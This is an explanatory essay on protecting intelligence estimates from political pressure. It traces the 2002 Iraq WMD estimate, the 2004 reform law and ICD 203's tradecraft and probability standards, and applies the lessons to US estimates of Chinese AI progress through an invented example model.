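# Protecting intelligence estimates of rival AI progress from political pressure

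## What is an intelligence estimate, and how can politics distort it?

An intelligence estimate is a written judgement by intelligence analysts about something that nobody can know for certain, such as how many missiles a rival has or whether its leaders mean to use them. In the United States, estimates are the work of the intelligence community, the 18 agencies and offices that collect and analyse intelligence under the coordination of the Director of National Intelligence. Presidents, cabinet secretaries, military commanders and members of Congress read estimates before they decide on wars, treaties and budgets. A government that believes a rival is about to overtake it in artificial intelligence (AI) may sabotage the rival's laboratories, take control of its own AI companies or refuse a pause in development. It will look to its intelligence agencies to support its belief about the rival.

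People who care about a decision have a reason to care about the wording of the estimate that informs it. Politicization means bending an estimate, or its use, to fit a political preference, and either leaders or analysts can do it. American safeguards against it include an ombudsman who hears analysts' complaints, second opinions from outside or rival teams, and written analytic standards, which followed a 2004 reform law. Those standards owe much to the failure of the October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons.

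### From request to finished estimate

The most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate, which contains the agencies' agreed judgments and any dissents. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how an estimate is produced. Someone in the executive branch, Congress or the military asks for it. A national intelligence officer, the senior official responsible for a region or topic, draws up the questions, finds drafters and sends the draft to the agencies. Their representatives then meet and argue over the text. An agency that cannot persuade the others may record its disagreement in a footnote. The heads of the agencies approve the result, usually on the day they receive it.

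In 2002 the estimate formally belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran both the CIA and the wider intelligence community. The heads of the other agencies could dissent but could not outvote the director. An estimate typically took three to six months, though analysts drafted one in about thirty minutes during the Suez crisis of 1956. CIA instructors told the committee that managers who approved intelligence papers often did not read the raw reports behind them. A reader at the White House is even further from those reports, and depends on the analysts to mark what they know, what they infer and how good their evidence is. Analysts express the quality of their evidence as a confidence level, which is separate from how probable they think the judgement is.

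Estimates cover both capability and intention, and the evidence for the two differs. A capability usually leaves traces, such as factories, purchases, test flights and new hires. Intention may exist only in the minds of a few leaders, who can change it suddenly, so analysts infer it from the leaders' past conduct and statements. In practice, judgements about one influence judgements about the other. *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay by the political scientist Joshua Rovner for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, gives Iraq as an example. After UN weapons inspectors left the country in 1998, analysts mostly had to estimate what Iraq possessed from what they assumed it wanted.

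### Forms of politicization

Rovner's doctoral dissertation, *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008), defines politicization as the manipulation of estimates to reflect policy preferences. In its crude, direct form, a leader orders a conclusion or threatens the analyst who will not supply it. Indirect politicization works through hints about which answer a leader would like and how providing it, or not, will affect people's careers.

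Selective requests can have the same effect without any hint. When officials repeatedly ask for evidence on only one side of a question, analysts spend their time on that side. Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA official whom Rovner quotes, described the result: "you start focusing on one thing instead of the other thing." This form of pressure is the hardest to police because leaders are entitled to ask hard questions, including about conclusions they dislike.

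Leaders can also leave the estimate unchanged but overstate it in public, presenting analysts' judgement as fact. Omission is harder to notice, because every remaining sentence may still be defensible after a caveat, a dissent or a doubt about a source is left out between the working paper and the version readers see.

Analysts can distort estimates too. In *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, Richard Betts of Columbia University describes the professional norm that intelligence staff gather and weigh evidence but do not use it to promote a policy. Rovner warns against assuming that analysts live up to this norm, since they have policy preferences too. Another source of distortion is a belief that leaders and analysts share from the start. Some writers would not call this politicization, but it belongs on the list because it makes manipulation unnecessary. Rovner calls this condition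 "excessive harmony", in which neither side challenges the other.

Rovner's "oversell model" uses domestic politics to explain why leaders press intelligence agencies. A leader who has publicly committed to a controversial policy needs to win over doubters, and agencies are unusually persuasive allies because the public assumes they know secrets. A president could otherwise ignore an estimate, since no law obliges presidents to heed one and they have their own sources of advice. After a public commitment, though, visible disagreement from an agency would hurt the leader's case. The leader therefore wants the agency's endorsement without hedges, even though pressing for it risks a damaging scandal over distorted intelligence.

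Rovner tested the idea on three pairs of cases: Lyndon Johnson's handling of intelligence on Vietnam at two different times, the Nixon and Ford administrations on Soviet strategic forces, and the American and British governments before the Iraq war. Johnson first ignored the intelligence and later politicized it, so his personality alone can't explain the change. Six cases are few, but the British one shows the mechanism unusually plainly. While the prime minister's staff prepared a public dossier on Iraq in 2002, Daniel Pruce of the communications office wrote: "The more we advertise that unsupported assertions…come from intelligence, the better."

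Rovner expects such episodes to do lasting damage. Estimates become more certain than the evidence justifies, and agencies grow reluctant to revisit them, especially after publication. Mistrust between analysts and officials then persists for years.

### How close should analysts stand to policy?

Two CIA veterans are now associated with opposite views on how close analysts should be to policymakers. Sherman Kent, a historian who chaired the Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, wanted analysts close enough to know what policymakers needed but distant enough to keep their judgement independent. Robert Gates, who headed the CIA's analysis in the 1980s and directed the agency from 1991 to 1993, thought distance was the greater danger, because analysts who did not know what officials were negotiating or worrying about wrote papers that nobody used. He wanted analysts in regular contact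 with the officials they served.

Kent and Gates agreed more than this contrast suggests. Kent also warned of a "sickness of irresponsibility", in which analysts guard their purity so closely that they play no part in decisions. Gates accepted that politicization was a real danger. But at his confirmation hearings in 1991, former subordinates accused him of slanting analysis of the Soviet Union to suit the director he had worked for. He denied it. Closeness leaves an official open to that suspicion whether or not it is deserved.

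A former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau described the problem to the commission that President George W. Bush appointed to study the intelligence failure on Iraq: the chief of intelligence must be close to the president for the intelligence to matter, but that closeness endangers objectivity. In September 2002, when a senator pointed out that no National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq existed, the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, replied that he saw the president six mornings a week.

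### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

The declassified summary, published as the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), states flatly that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". Most agencies also believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The agencies put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons, and thought a small Iraqi drone was probably meant to deliver biological agents.

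After the invasion of March 2003, American-led investigators searched Iraq and found that it had abandoned its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles. In 2005 Bush's commission, usually known by the names of its chairmen, Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, concluded that "these assessments were all wrong." The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its report, gives the fullest account of how the errors arose. It credits only the judgement that Iraq had missiles of longer range than the UN allowed.

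The nuclear judgement rested mainly on aluminium tubes. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. CIA analysts believed the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Army's experts on conventional weapons supported them, arguing that the walls were too thick to make good rocket bodies. But Iraq already used tubes of exactly the same dimensions and alloy for an 81-millimetre rocket, and had declared this to inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department had circulated the measurements in August 2001, but the Army analysts said they had not seen them.

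Nearly everyone agreed that the tubes *could* be used in a centrifuge, and many analysts went from that to concluding that Iraq intended them for one. They took the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of high priority, although an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a tube with looser tolerances. When a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket from which Iraq had copied its own, the agency refused on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. Analysts treated even Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a "cover story", and so as further evidence of a nuclear purpose.

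The agencies relied almost entirely on one source for their judgment about Iraq's biological weapons, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball". He had told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile plants. The service would not let Americans question him, but it passed its notes to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's analytic agency. The DIA sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check his reliability. The agencies had judged in earlier estimates that Iraq could have biological weapons. In the 2002 estimate, they judged with high confidence that it did.

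Three other sources seemed to corroborate Curveball, with one report each. The DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, and his claim went into the estimate. Doubts about Curveball himself were circulating inside the CIA before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about mobile plants to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but nobody told Powell. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reporting in May 2004.

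#### The dissents

The Bureau of Intelligence and Research, the State Department's small analytic office, wrote the clearest dissent. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons, but found the evidence "inadequate to support" the judgement that he was running a coherent programme to get them. It thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets, citing the huge quantity, how the Iraqis tested them and how little they did to hide the purchase. In an annex on page 84, it also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

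Energy Department analysts, the government's centrifuge experts, agreed about the tubes. They still joined the majority in judging that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, based on other evidence that included the African uranium reports. No other agency gave those reports much weight, and the documents behind them proved to be forgeries. The Energy analysts told the commission that nobody had pressed them, but one added that the department "did not want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq was not rebuilding. The remark suggests that the analysts could see which answer would be awkward without being told.

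The estimate recorded all this, so the formal process for dissent worked. But the phrase "most agencies" gave a false picture of expert opinion on the tubes. The Senate committee found that the agencies that analyse intelligence from every kind of source were evenly divided, with the CIA and DIA on one side and the Energy and State departments on the other. The CIA and DIA were in the majority only because two agencies that mainly collect signals and imagery sided with them.

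#### Three weeks

The US intelligence community had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes. Four Democratic senators asked for one between 9 and 17 September 2002, as a vote on war approached. Officers assembled a draft largely from older papers, sent it out on 23 September, held a single all-day meeting on the 25th and had the text approved and printed on 1 October. They skipped the usual peer review and the panel of outside experts. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which manages such estimates, said that outside experts would have been only "an amen chorus" agreeing with the draft.

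*The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the same Senate Intelligence Committee inquiry, consists largely of staff interviews in which analysts complained about the pace. A State Department analyst disagreed with the judgement about the drone but never joined the Air Force's footnote against it, and blamed the speed of the process. Several CIA analysts wished the sentence on chemical and biological weapons had begun with "we judge". Most said their basic conclusions would have stood, and the committee agreed that haste had not caused the fundamental errors. That seems right, since the analysts who wrote the estimate had believed in the weapons for years. It is less clear that the lack of an outside panel made no difference, because a rocket engineer could have told them that such tubes were ordinary.

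Three days after approving the estimate, the community released a public version. White House deputies had requested a public paper in May, months before any senator asked for an estimate. Its editors took out "we judge" and "we assess", presenting opinions as facts. The responsible officer said he had avoided "we" for style, because he did not yet know which part of the government would sign the paper. The public version also left out the Air Force's footnote, the State Department's alternative view, and the acknowledgment that the community had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile. It added a phrase about a possible biological attack on the American homeland.

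### Did pressure shape the estimate?

The Senate committee reported in July 2004 that it had found no evidence of officials trying to coerce or influence analysts to change their judgements on Iraqi weapons, including during Vice President Dick Cheney's visits to the CIA. It blamed "group think", a shared presumption so strong that nobody used the existing techniques for challenging it, such as appointing a devil's advocate. Robb and Silberman's commission largely agreed the next year. Every analyst it questioned denied having altered a judgement under political pressure. But it found that the expectation of war and the common belief in Iraqi weapons had created a climate in which analysts accepted dubious information too readily, and that some of them sensed that contrary conclusions would be unwelcome.

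The committee's Democrats signed the report but disputed this part of it. John D. Rockefeller, their senior member, objected in the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* that the report failed to convey the "environment of intense pressure" that senior officials had created by announcing their own conclusions first. Much of the Democrats' evidence concerned Iraq's supposed links to al-Qaeda rather than its weapons. Pentagon officials with a parallel analysis of those links had confronted the CIA's analysts in person, and analysts did report pressure, mostly repeated questioning. Yet they did not give in, and the committee judged their conclusion on Iraqi complicity in al-Qaeda attacks reasonable. The estimates were sounder on this subject, where the pressure was most open, than on weapons, where analysts and officials already agreed and the estimates were badly wrong.

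Both inquiries were also limited in scope. The committee postponed the question of how leaders had used the intelligence, and the commission had no authority to investigate it, according to its own statement, quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. When the committee returned to the question in 2008, its majority concluded that official statements had gone beyond the intelligence. The Republican minority attacked that conclusion, according to the National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*.

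Paul Pillar, then the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, was responsible for the public paper. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2006, he argued that asking analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms would reveal only the crudest politicization. He compared the subtler kind to a steady wind that analysts lean with, perhaps without noticing. Papers that suit the policy also pass through review more easily than papers that do not. His larger complaint was that the administration had already decided on war and used intelligence to justify it. The holder of Pillar's post had also told the commission that he did not see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion from the evidence they had. The two positions are compatible, but the second limits how much of the analysts' conclusion political pressure can explain.

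Rovner goes further, arguing that pressure changed the substance of the estimates. He says they were candid about their gaps until mid-2002 and grew ominous that summer, once the White House needed public support. His best example is the upper figure of 500 tons for chemical agent, five times the previous maximum, which he attributes to the size of Iraq's stockpile before 1991 and not to any new information. The Senate committee instead attributed the higher estimate to reports of suspicious shipments in the spring of 2002, which depended on the sighting of a particular type of tanker truck. *Intelligence Failures* (2004), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compares the estimates before and after the shift and concludes more cautiously that the change "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

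The dates count against the strongest version of Rovner's case. CIA analysts had decided in 2001 that the tubes were for centrifuges, and Curveball's stories were already raising the biological weapons estimates in 2000, under President Bill Clinton. Pressure in the summer of 2002 cannot have caused either error. That pressure better explains why the public text left out the doubts, and why nobody reopened the question when inspectors returned in November 2002 and found nothing. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA replied that Iraq was fooling the agency.

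That stubbornness continued even after the political pressure over the war had passed. After a CIA analyst established that Curveball was lying, his office director accused him in late 2003 of "making waves," and he later had to leave the unit. Carnegie Endowment (2005) called this episode the most damning evidence against the commission's finding of no politicization. The commission treated it as bad management. Under either interpretation, other analysts would have learned that speaking up could hurt their careers.

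An estimate of a rival's AI raises the same problem. Much of what a Chinese laboratory can do is hidden from outsiders, and what they can count, such as chips, data centres and researchers, could serve a commercial product or a weapon, just as the tubes could serve a rocket or a centrifuge. Analysts would have to fill the gaps with assumptions about what Beijing wants. A president who had publicly staked a policy on winning a race, or on a pause being safe, would have the motive Rovner describes for wanting the agencies' endorsement. Timing would also be difficult. An estimate that takes three to six months may describe models that newer ones have already replaced, while one that takes three weeks may be issued, as in 2002, before any outside expert has read it.

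## What do the post-2004 standards require, and do they work?

The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* reorganised American intelligence after the agencies failed to foresee the September 2001 attacks and misjudged Iraq's weapons. It created the post of Director of National Intelligence and a staff to support it, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Three short sections of the law deal with the honesty of analysis.

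Section 1017 requires the director to make someone responsible for alternative analysis, meaning any organised attempt to test an estimate by arguing for a different conclusion. Agencies must conduct it "as appropriate". The law does not specify which estimates need it, who should do the arguing or whether policymakers see the result.

Section 1019 orders the director to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence products are timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and sound in their tradecraft, or working methods. That person or office may oversee analysis in general but may not help write any product. Each year, the same person or office chooses topics, reviews products on them in detail and may recommend improvements. A review should check whether a product described the reliability of its sources, expressed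 uncertainty properly, distinguished evidence from assumptions and judgements, and considered alternatives where appropriate.

Section 1020 requires an official in ODNI to whom its analysts can bring complaints of politicization or poor method, in practice the analytic ombudsman.

All three sections place duties on the director, and none forbids a president, cabinet secretary or White House aide from pressing for a particular answer.

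### The nine tradecraft standards

In June 2007 ODNI issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which turned the law into working rules. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, reissued it in January 2015. The law had four tradecraft standards. The directive had eight in 2007 and nine in 2015, according to the National Intelligence University (2024), the intelligence community's own college.

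ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the directive is formally titled, sets five analytic standards. Analysts must be objective, which includes knowing their own assumptions and changing an old judgement when new developments call for it. They must be independent of political consideration, so they may not shape an assessment to advocate a policy. Their work must reach readers in time for them to act on it. It must draw on all available sources and identify important gaps. Finally, it must meet the nine tradecraft standards:

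| Tradecraft standard | What an analytic product must do |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods, including their age, possible bias and possible deception |
| 2. Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of major judgements and the analyst's confidence in their basis, and explain both |
| 3. Evidence and judgement | Keep information apart from assumptions and judgements, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong |
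| 4. Alternatives | Identify and assess other plausible explanations or outcomes |
| 5. Relevance | Address what the analysis means for the people who will use it |
| 6. Argument | Put a clear main message first and support it, acknowledging significant contrary information |
| 7. Change | Explain how major judgements differ from earlier ones, or agree with them |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgements the information allows, without avoiding hard ones for fear of being wrong |
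| 9. Visuals | Use charts, maps and images where they make the message clearer |

The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that analysts may think usefulness to decision-makers matters little because it comes fifth among the standards, on the sixth page of an eight-page document. Other critics say the standards are common sense that good analysts followed long before 2004. Good analysts may have done so, but the 2002 estimate on Iraq stated a judgement about chemical weapons as fact, which the third standard now forbids.

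### Probability and confidence

In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report meant that it would probably fail, with odds of success of about three in ten. Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. ICD 203 tries to prevent such misunderstandings with a fixed vocabulary of seven steps:

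| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts should take all their terms from one column. If they mix "likely" with "probable", they must add a note that the two mean the same. The scale has no term for zero or 100 percent, and it does not include "could", "might" or "possibly". Its ranges are wide. "Likely", for example, covers everything from slightly above 50 percent to 80 percent.

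Confidence is separate from likelihood. Anyone who has examined a fair coin can put the probability of heads at 50 percent with high confidence. An analyst with one unreliable source on a secret laboratory might also arrive at 50 percent, but with low confidence, because the next report could change the estimate completely. The directive bans putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can mistake a phrase such as "high confidence that an attack is likely" for "very likely". It lists what confidence may rest on, such as the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the subject. But it does not define high, moderate or low confidence, as it does degrees of likelihood with percentages, so two agencies could use the same confidence level for quite different evidence.

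### Evaluation and training

Every agency must evaluate its own products against the standards and report each year to ODNI, which runs a wider programme of reviews. Neither the law nor the directive sets a penalty for a bad paper. The main incentives are the evaluations and whatever weight an agency gives the standards when deciding promotions and bonuses.

In December 2022 Congress required annual training in ICD 203, and ODNI later amended the directive to match. The training law, set out in full in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, requires the head of each agency to certify to Congress every year whether all the agency's analysts have completed the course and, if not, to explain why. The law is due to expire on 23 December 2027.

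The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) changed these rules in December 2025. The training must now be a stand-alone course, and it must teach analysts how to report bias, politicization and other breaches of the standards. The bill described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) would instead have had the course teach analysts how to avoid political bias. The enacted wording shifts the focus from politicization that analysts may commit to politicization they may witness.

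The same act requires a yearly survey of analytic objectivity across the intelligence community. For two years, five agencies must also run their own surveys: the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. These agencies must ask analysts whether they see bias or politicization, which products are most affected and whether anyone reported it. The Senate version would have covered every agency and sent the results to the congressional intelligence committees, but the enacted section does not require anyone to send them.

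The 2004 law also required a yearly written report to Congress on ODNI's reviews of intelligence products. Congress replaced the report with a briefing in 2019 and abolished the briefing in December 2025. It will still receive a yearly report on complaints to ombudsmen, which must now list each product that drew a complaint, but the law no longer guarantees that it will hear about a weak paper that only ODNI's reviewers noticed. ICD 203 still requires ODNI to prepare its findings for Congress, though a director can change that directive without asking Congress.

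### Whom the directive binds

ICD 203 applies to the intelligence community as defined by the National Security Act, which covers 18 agencies and offices, including ODNI. The president can add another office, and so can the director of national intelligence jointly with the head of that office's department. The directive governs analytic products but exempts purely law-enforcement information.

These limits do not apply to many of the people who shape what Washington believes about Chinese AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, is part of the Commerce Department and is not an intelligence agency. AI companies give officials their own accounts of how close their Chinese competitors are, White House advisers write memoranda, and presidents make speeches. A White House paper on Chinese AI could quote an intelligence estimate and omit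 its probabilities and dissents without breaking any rule in ICD 203.

A director could also rewrite or withdraw the directive. Section 1019's requirement that products be objective and politically independent would remain, because only Congress can repeal it, but the probability scale and most of the detail exist only in the directive.

### Rewriting one bad sentence

Suppose that a draft paper on an invented Chinese AI model, Model X, begins like this:

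> Sources confirm that Model X has caught up with the best American models, and we assess with high confidence that China could soon take the lead, so Washington must act now.

Analysts may explain what a development means for the United States, but they would have to cut the final clause, "Washington must act now," because it advocates a policy.

"Caught up", "the lead" and "soon" need meanings that somebody could later check. If the writer had in mind software, models on public sale and the middle of next year, the sentence becomes:

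> Sources confirm that Model X is as good at writing software as the best American model on sale, and we assess with high confidence that a Chinese company could release a better one by 30 June.

The word "sources" still conceals who they are. The writer checks and finds that the claim of equality comes from the developer's launch announcement. American testers got a different result. The draft should give both, and keep them apart from the judgement:

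> Model X's developer, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, claims that the model writes software as well as the best American model on sale. In US government tests, Model X completed 61 percent of a set of programming tasks and the American model completed 68 percent. We assess with high confidence that a Chinese company could release a better model than any American one by 30 June.

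"Could" is not on the scale, so the writer has to choose a probability. On reflection, the writer thinks the chance is about one in three:

> A Chinese company is unlikely to release a model that beats every American one on these tasks by 30 June.

The confidence level goes into a sentence of its own, with the reason for it. The assumptions, the alternative, the signs to watch for, the change from earlier work and the implications follow:

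> We have low confidence in this judgement because we have tested only the public version of Model X and know little about what its developer is training now. We assume that the developer is not holding back a much stronger model. If it is, the real gap is smaller than seven points or has already closed. Large new purchases of chips would lead us to raise the probability. In March we judged a Chinese lead by June very unlikely. We have since raised the probability because the gap on the same tasks has narrowed from fifteen points to seven. A Chinese lead would give foreign buyers a reason to abandon American software tools.

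Most of the original's alarm came from an advertisement and the word "could". The new version is much longer, and a busy reader may read only the first line. The sixth tradecraft standard requires the main message to come first, so the paragraph should open with the sentence containing "unlikely".

The rewritten claim can be checked, but the analyst may still have misjudged the odds, and nothing in the exercise would reveal that before June.

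### Do the standards make estimates clearer?

Supporters say the standards make estimates clearer and more accurate and protect them from political pressure. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an estimate can be clear but wrong, or accurate but written to please its readers.

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, ran the first experiments on whether different people apply the standards in the same way. Raters used a simplified version of ODNI's rating form to score reports that answered self-contained reasoning problems. In the first experiment, 41 postgraduates in London had about half an hour to study the form and then scored 27 reports, with three raters per report. Their agreement was poor. On a measure where 0 means no consistency between raters and 1 means perfect consistency, they reached 0.29 when every criterion counted equally and about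 zero when the researchers gave some criteria more weight than others.

In the second experiment, 36 other students practised first, spending 45 minutes in groups of two or three reading a sample report and agreeing on its score. Agreement among the students then rose to 0.61 with equal weights and 0.49 with unequal ones. With equal weights, the correlation between their scores and those of experienced evaluators also rose, from 0.29 to 0.61.

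Marcoci and colleagues, whose work ODNI's research arm funded, call this good news for the standards, but the evidence is weaker than the figures suggest. The 0.61 comes from only ten reports, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from below zero to 0.89. The researchers also chose reports on which the first raters had agreed least, so some improvement was likely by chance. The students who practised together then scored the same report, so they may have learned to agree with one another without learning to interpret the standards as others would.

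Even after practice, raters disagreed substantially about how well a report described its sources, whether its judgements were accurate and whether its logic was clear. A reader of an estimate about a secretive laboratory most needs an evaluator's help on those points. The researchers conclude that nobody should evaluate a report alone. ODNI's own procedure has two evaluators who compare their scores and a third who checks them. *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* (Van Gelder, 2019) found little research on whether separate teams using ODNI's form would reach the same answer.

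Policymakers read estimates without a form or a practice session, and the evidence on ordinary readers is less encouraging. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested a similar vocabulary using sentences from the UN climate panel's reports. The panel defined "very likely" as more than 90 percent, but readers took it to mean considerably less, even when they had the panel's definitions available. Printing the percentages beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning, but ICD 203 does not require analysts to do this.

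Readers may also interpret an estimate's wording to fit what they already believe. Researchers compared the accuracy of US intelligence reports with that of the intelligence community's internal prediction market, in which participants trade on whether events will happen. To get a probability from each report, they had people read it and estimate what probability the text implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on the comparison, objects that these estimates correlated strongly with the readers' own opinions about the events. If so, readers who already expected an event tended to infer a higher probability from the report. A president convinced that China is about to overtake the United States could likewise take "likely" to mean a higher probability than the analysts intended.

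It is still reasonable to think that a fixed scale makes estimates clearer. Analysts can't use "could" and must make a choice that other people can examine, as the example of Model X shows. But none of these experiments compared how well readers understood real estimates written with and without ICD 203.

### Do they make estimates more accurate?

There is much less evidence that following the standards makes judgements more accurate. Marcoci and colleagues expressly left that question for later research. They cite the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who called the belief that following process standards leads to accurate judgement a "massive institutional bet". Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the first version of the directive, said that data on thousands of products showed that analysis was improving. But ODNI's reviews score products against the standards, so a rising score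 may show only that analysts have become better at meeting them.

The score sheet that the researchers adapted from ODNI's has a criterion named "makes accurate judgments and assessments", but its three marks (unclear, conditioned and unconditioned) measure how plainly an analyst has committed to a judgement. A firm, unqualified judgement can earn the highest mark even if it later proves false.

The best evidence on the accuracy of real estimates comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Experts from outside the analysts'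 division then determined what had happened.

In 94 percent of 1,514 forecasts, the analysts gave a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that did not. Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0. Perfect forecasts score 0. The analysts scored 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events in the study that happened.

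The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, meaning that they understood the situation better than their probabilities suggested. The correction that best fitted the results raised a 75 percent forecast to 90 percent. The underconfidence was worse on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policy. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) found the same combination of skill and underconfidence in another 2,013 forecasts, which analysts had expressed in words.

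These results show that intelligence analysts can forecast, but they do not test ICD 203, because the directive does not bind Canadians and the study had no comparison group working without standards. The researchers also excluded forecasts that were too unclear to score. About 16 percent had no number, only words such as "could" or "might", and about 20 percent of the rest had ambiguous outcomes. Counting the excluded forecasts as uncertain made the average score only slightly worse, so the exclusions do not explain the good result.

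A more serious limit for AI is that Mandel and Barnes scored only forecasts of events, most of which observers could confirm or rule out within about a year. They left out explanations of past or ongoing events, which made up about a quarter of all the judgements in the reports. The judgement that Iraq possessed chemical weapons was not a forecast, and neither is a judgement that a Chinese laboratory has a powerful unreleased model. Skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to judging hidden capabilities, where analysts may wait years to find out whether they were right and so learn little from their mistakes.

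American agencies could collect similar evidence by recording the probabilities they assign and checking them against outcomes. According to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021), most intelligence organisations do not do this, so they do not know how accurate their forecasts are.

#### Structured techniques

ICD 203 also requires analysts to use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". Agencies therefore teach structured techniques, and one of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst draws a table with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one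 already believes.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the technique on working analysts. One group, recently trained in the technique, used it on a task with known correct probabilities. Another group from the same intake, without that training, did the task however they liked. The trained analysts were slightly less accurate, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another. When the researchers instead adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61 percent.

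In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty analysts to use the technique or not, then examined their written workings. Those trained in the technique skipped some of its steps. The evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have increased error. The two papers appear to draw on the same experiment, so they should count as one test.

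Part of the failure may come from the table's design, which leaves out how probable each explanation was at the start. An analyst comparing "the laboratory has made a secret breakthrough" with "the laboratory is progressing normally" would start by treating the two as equally likely, although breakthroughs are rare. Analysts may also not have the weakness that the technique is meant to correct. Dhami, Belton, de Werd and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, report that the earlier experiments found little confirmation bias among British analysts.

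Other structured techniques have even less evidence behind them. A review that Marcoci and colleagues cite covered twelve techniques from the US government's handbook for analysts. Researchers had studied six of them, produced credible research on three, and found only one that worked consistently. Considering alternatives may still be useful, but an agency cannot point to a completed table as evidence that its estimate is right.

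### Do they help analysts resist pressure?

No experiment described here put an analyst or a rater under political pressure, so this claim is supported only by argument. The directive's rule on political independence is strongly worded, but it applies to the assessment and the analyst who writes it. It often doesn't cover the official who wants a different answer.

Rules about analytic method also leave room for pressure. A superior who wanted a more alarming paper on Model X could change "unlikely" to "roughly even chance" and "low confidence" to "moderate confidence" without changing anything else in the paragraph. An evaluator applying the nine standards would have little to object to, and the scale would reveal the change only to someone who had seen both drafts. The standards also apply to one paper at a time, so they cannot catch selective requests. An official could ask only for papers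 on signs of a Chinese lead, and each paper could meet all nine standards.

The standards also don't make people willing to apply them. When a colleague raised doubts about Curveball, the source for Iraq's supposed mobile weapons plants, a senior CIA official replied that the war was "going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". Marcoci and colleagues cite the exchange to illustrate the view that politics did more damage in 2002 than poor method. A rule on describing sources would have made it harder to leave that doubt out of a paper, but someone would still have had to insist on following the rule.

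The standards do help analysts resist political pressure by giving them neutral grounds for refusing. It is easier to tell a superior that the evidence does not support "very likely" than to say "you are politicizing this estimate". The requirement to explain changes in judgement is especially useful, because a conclusion that changes without new evidence needs a written reason, and a later investigator can ask who supplied it.

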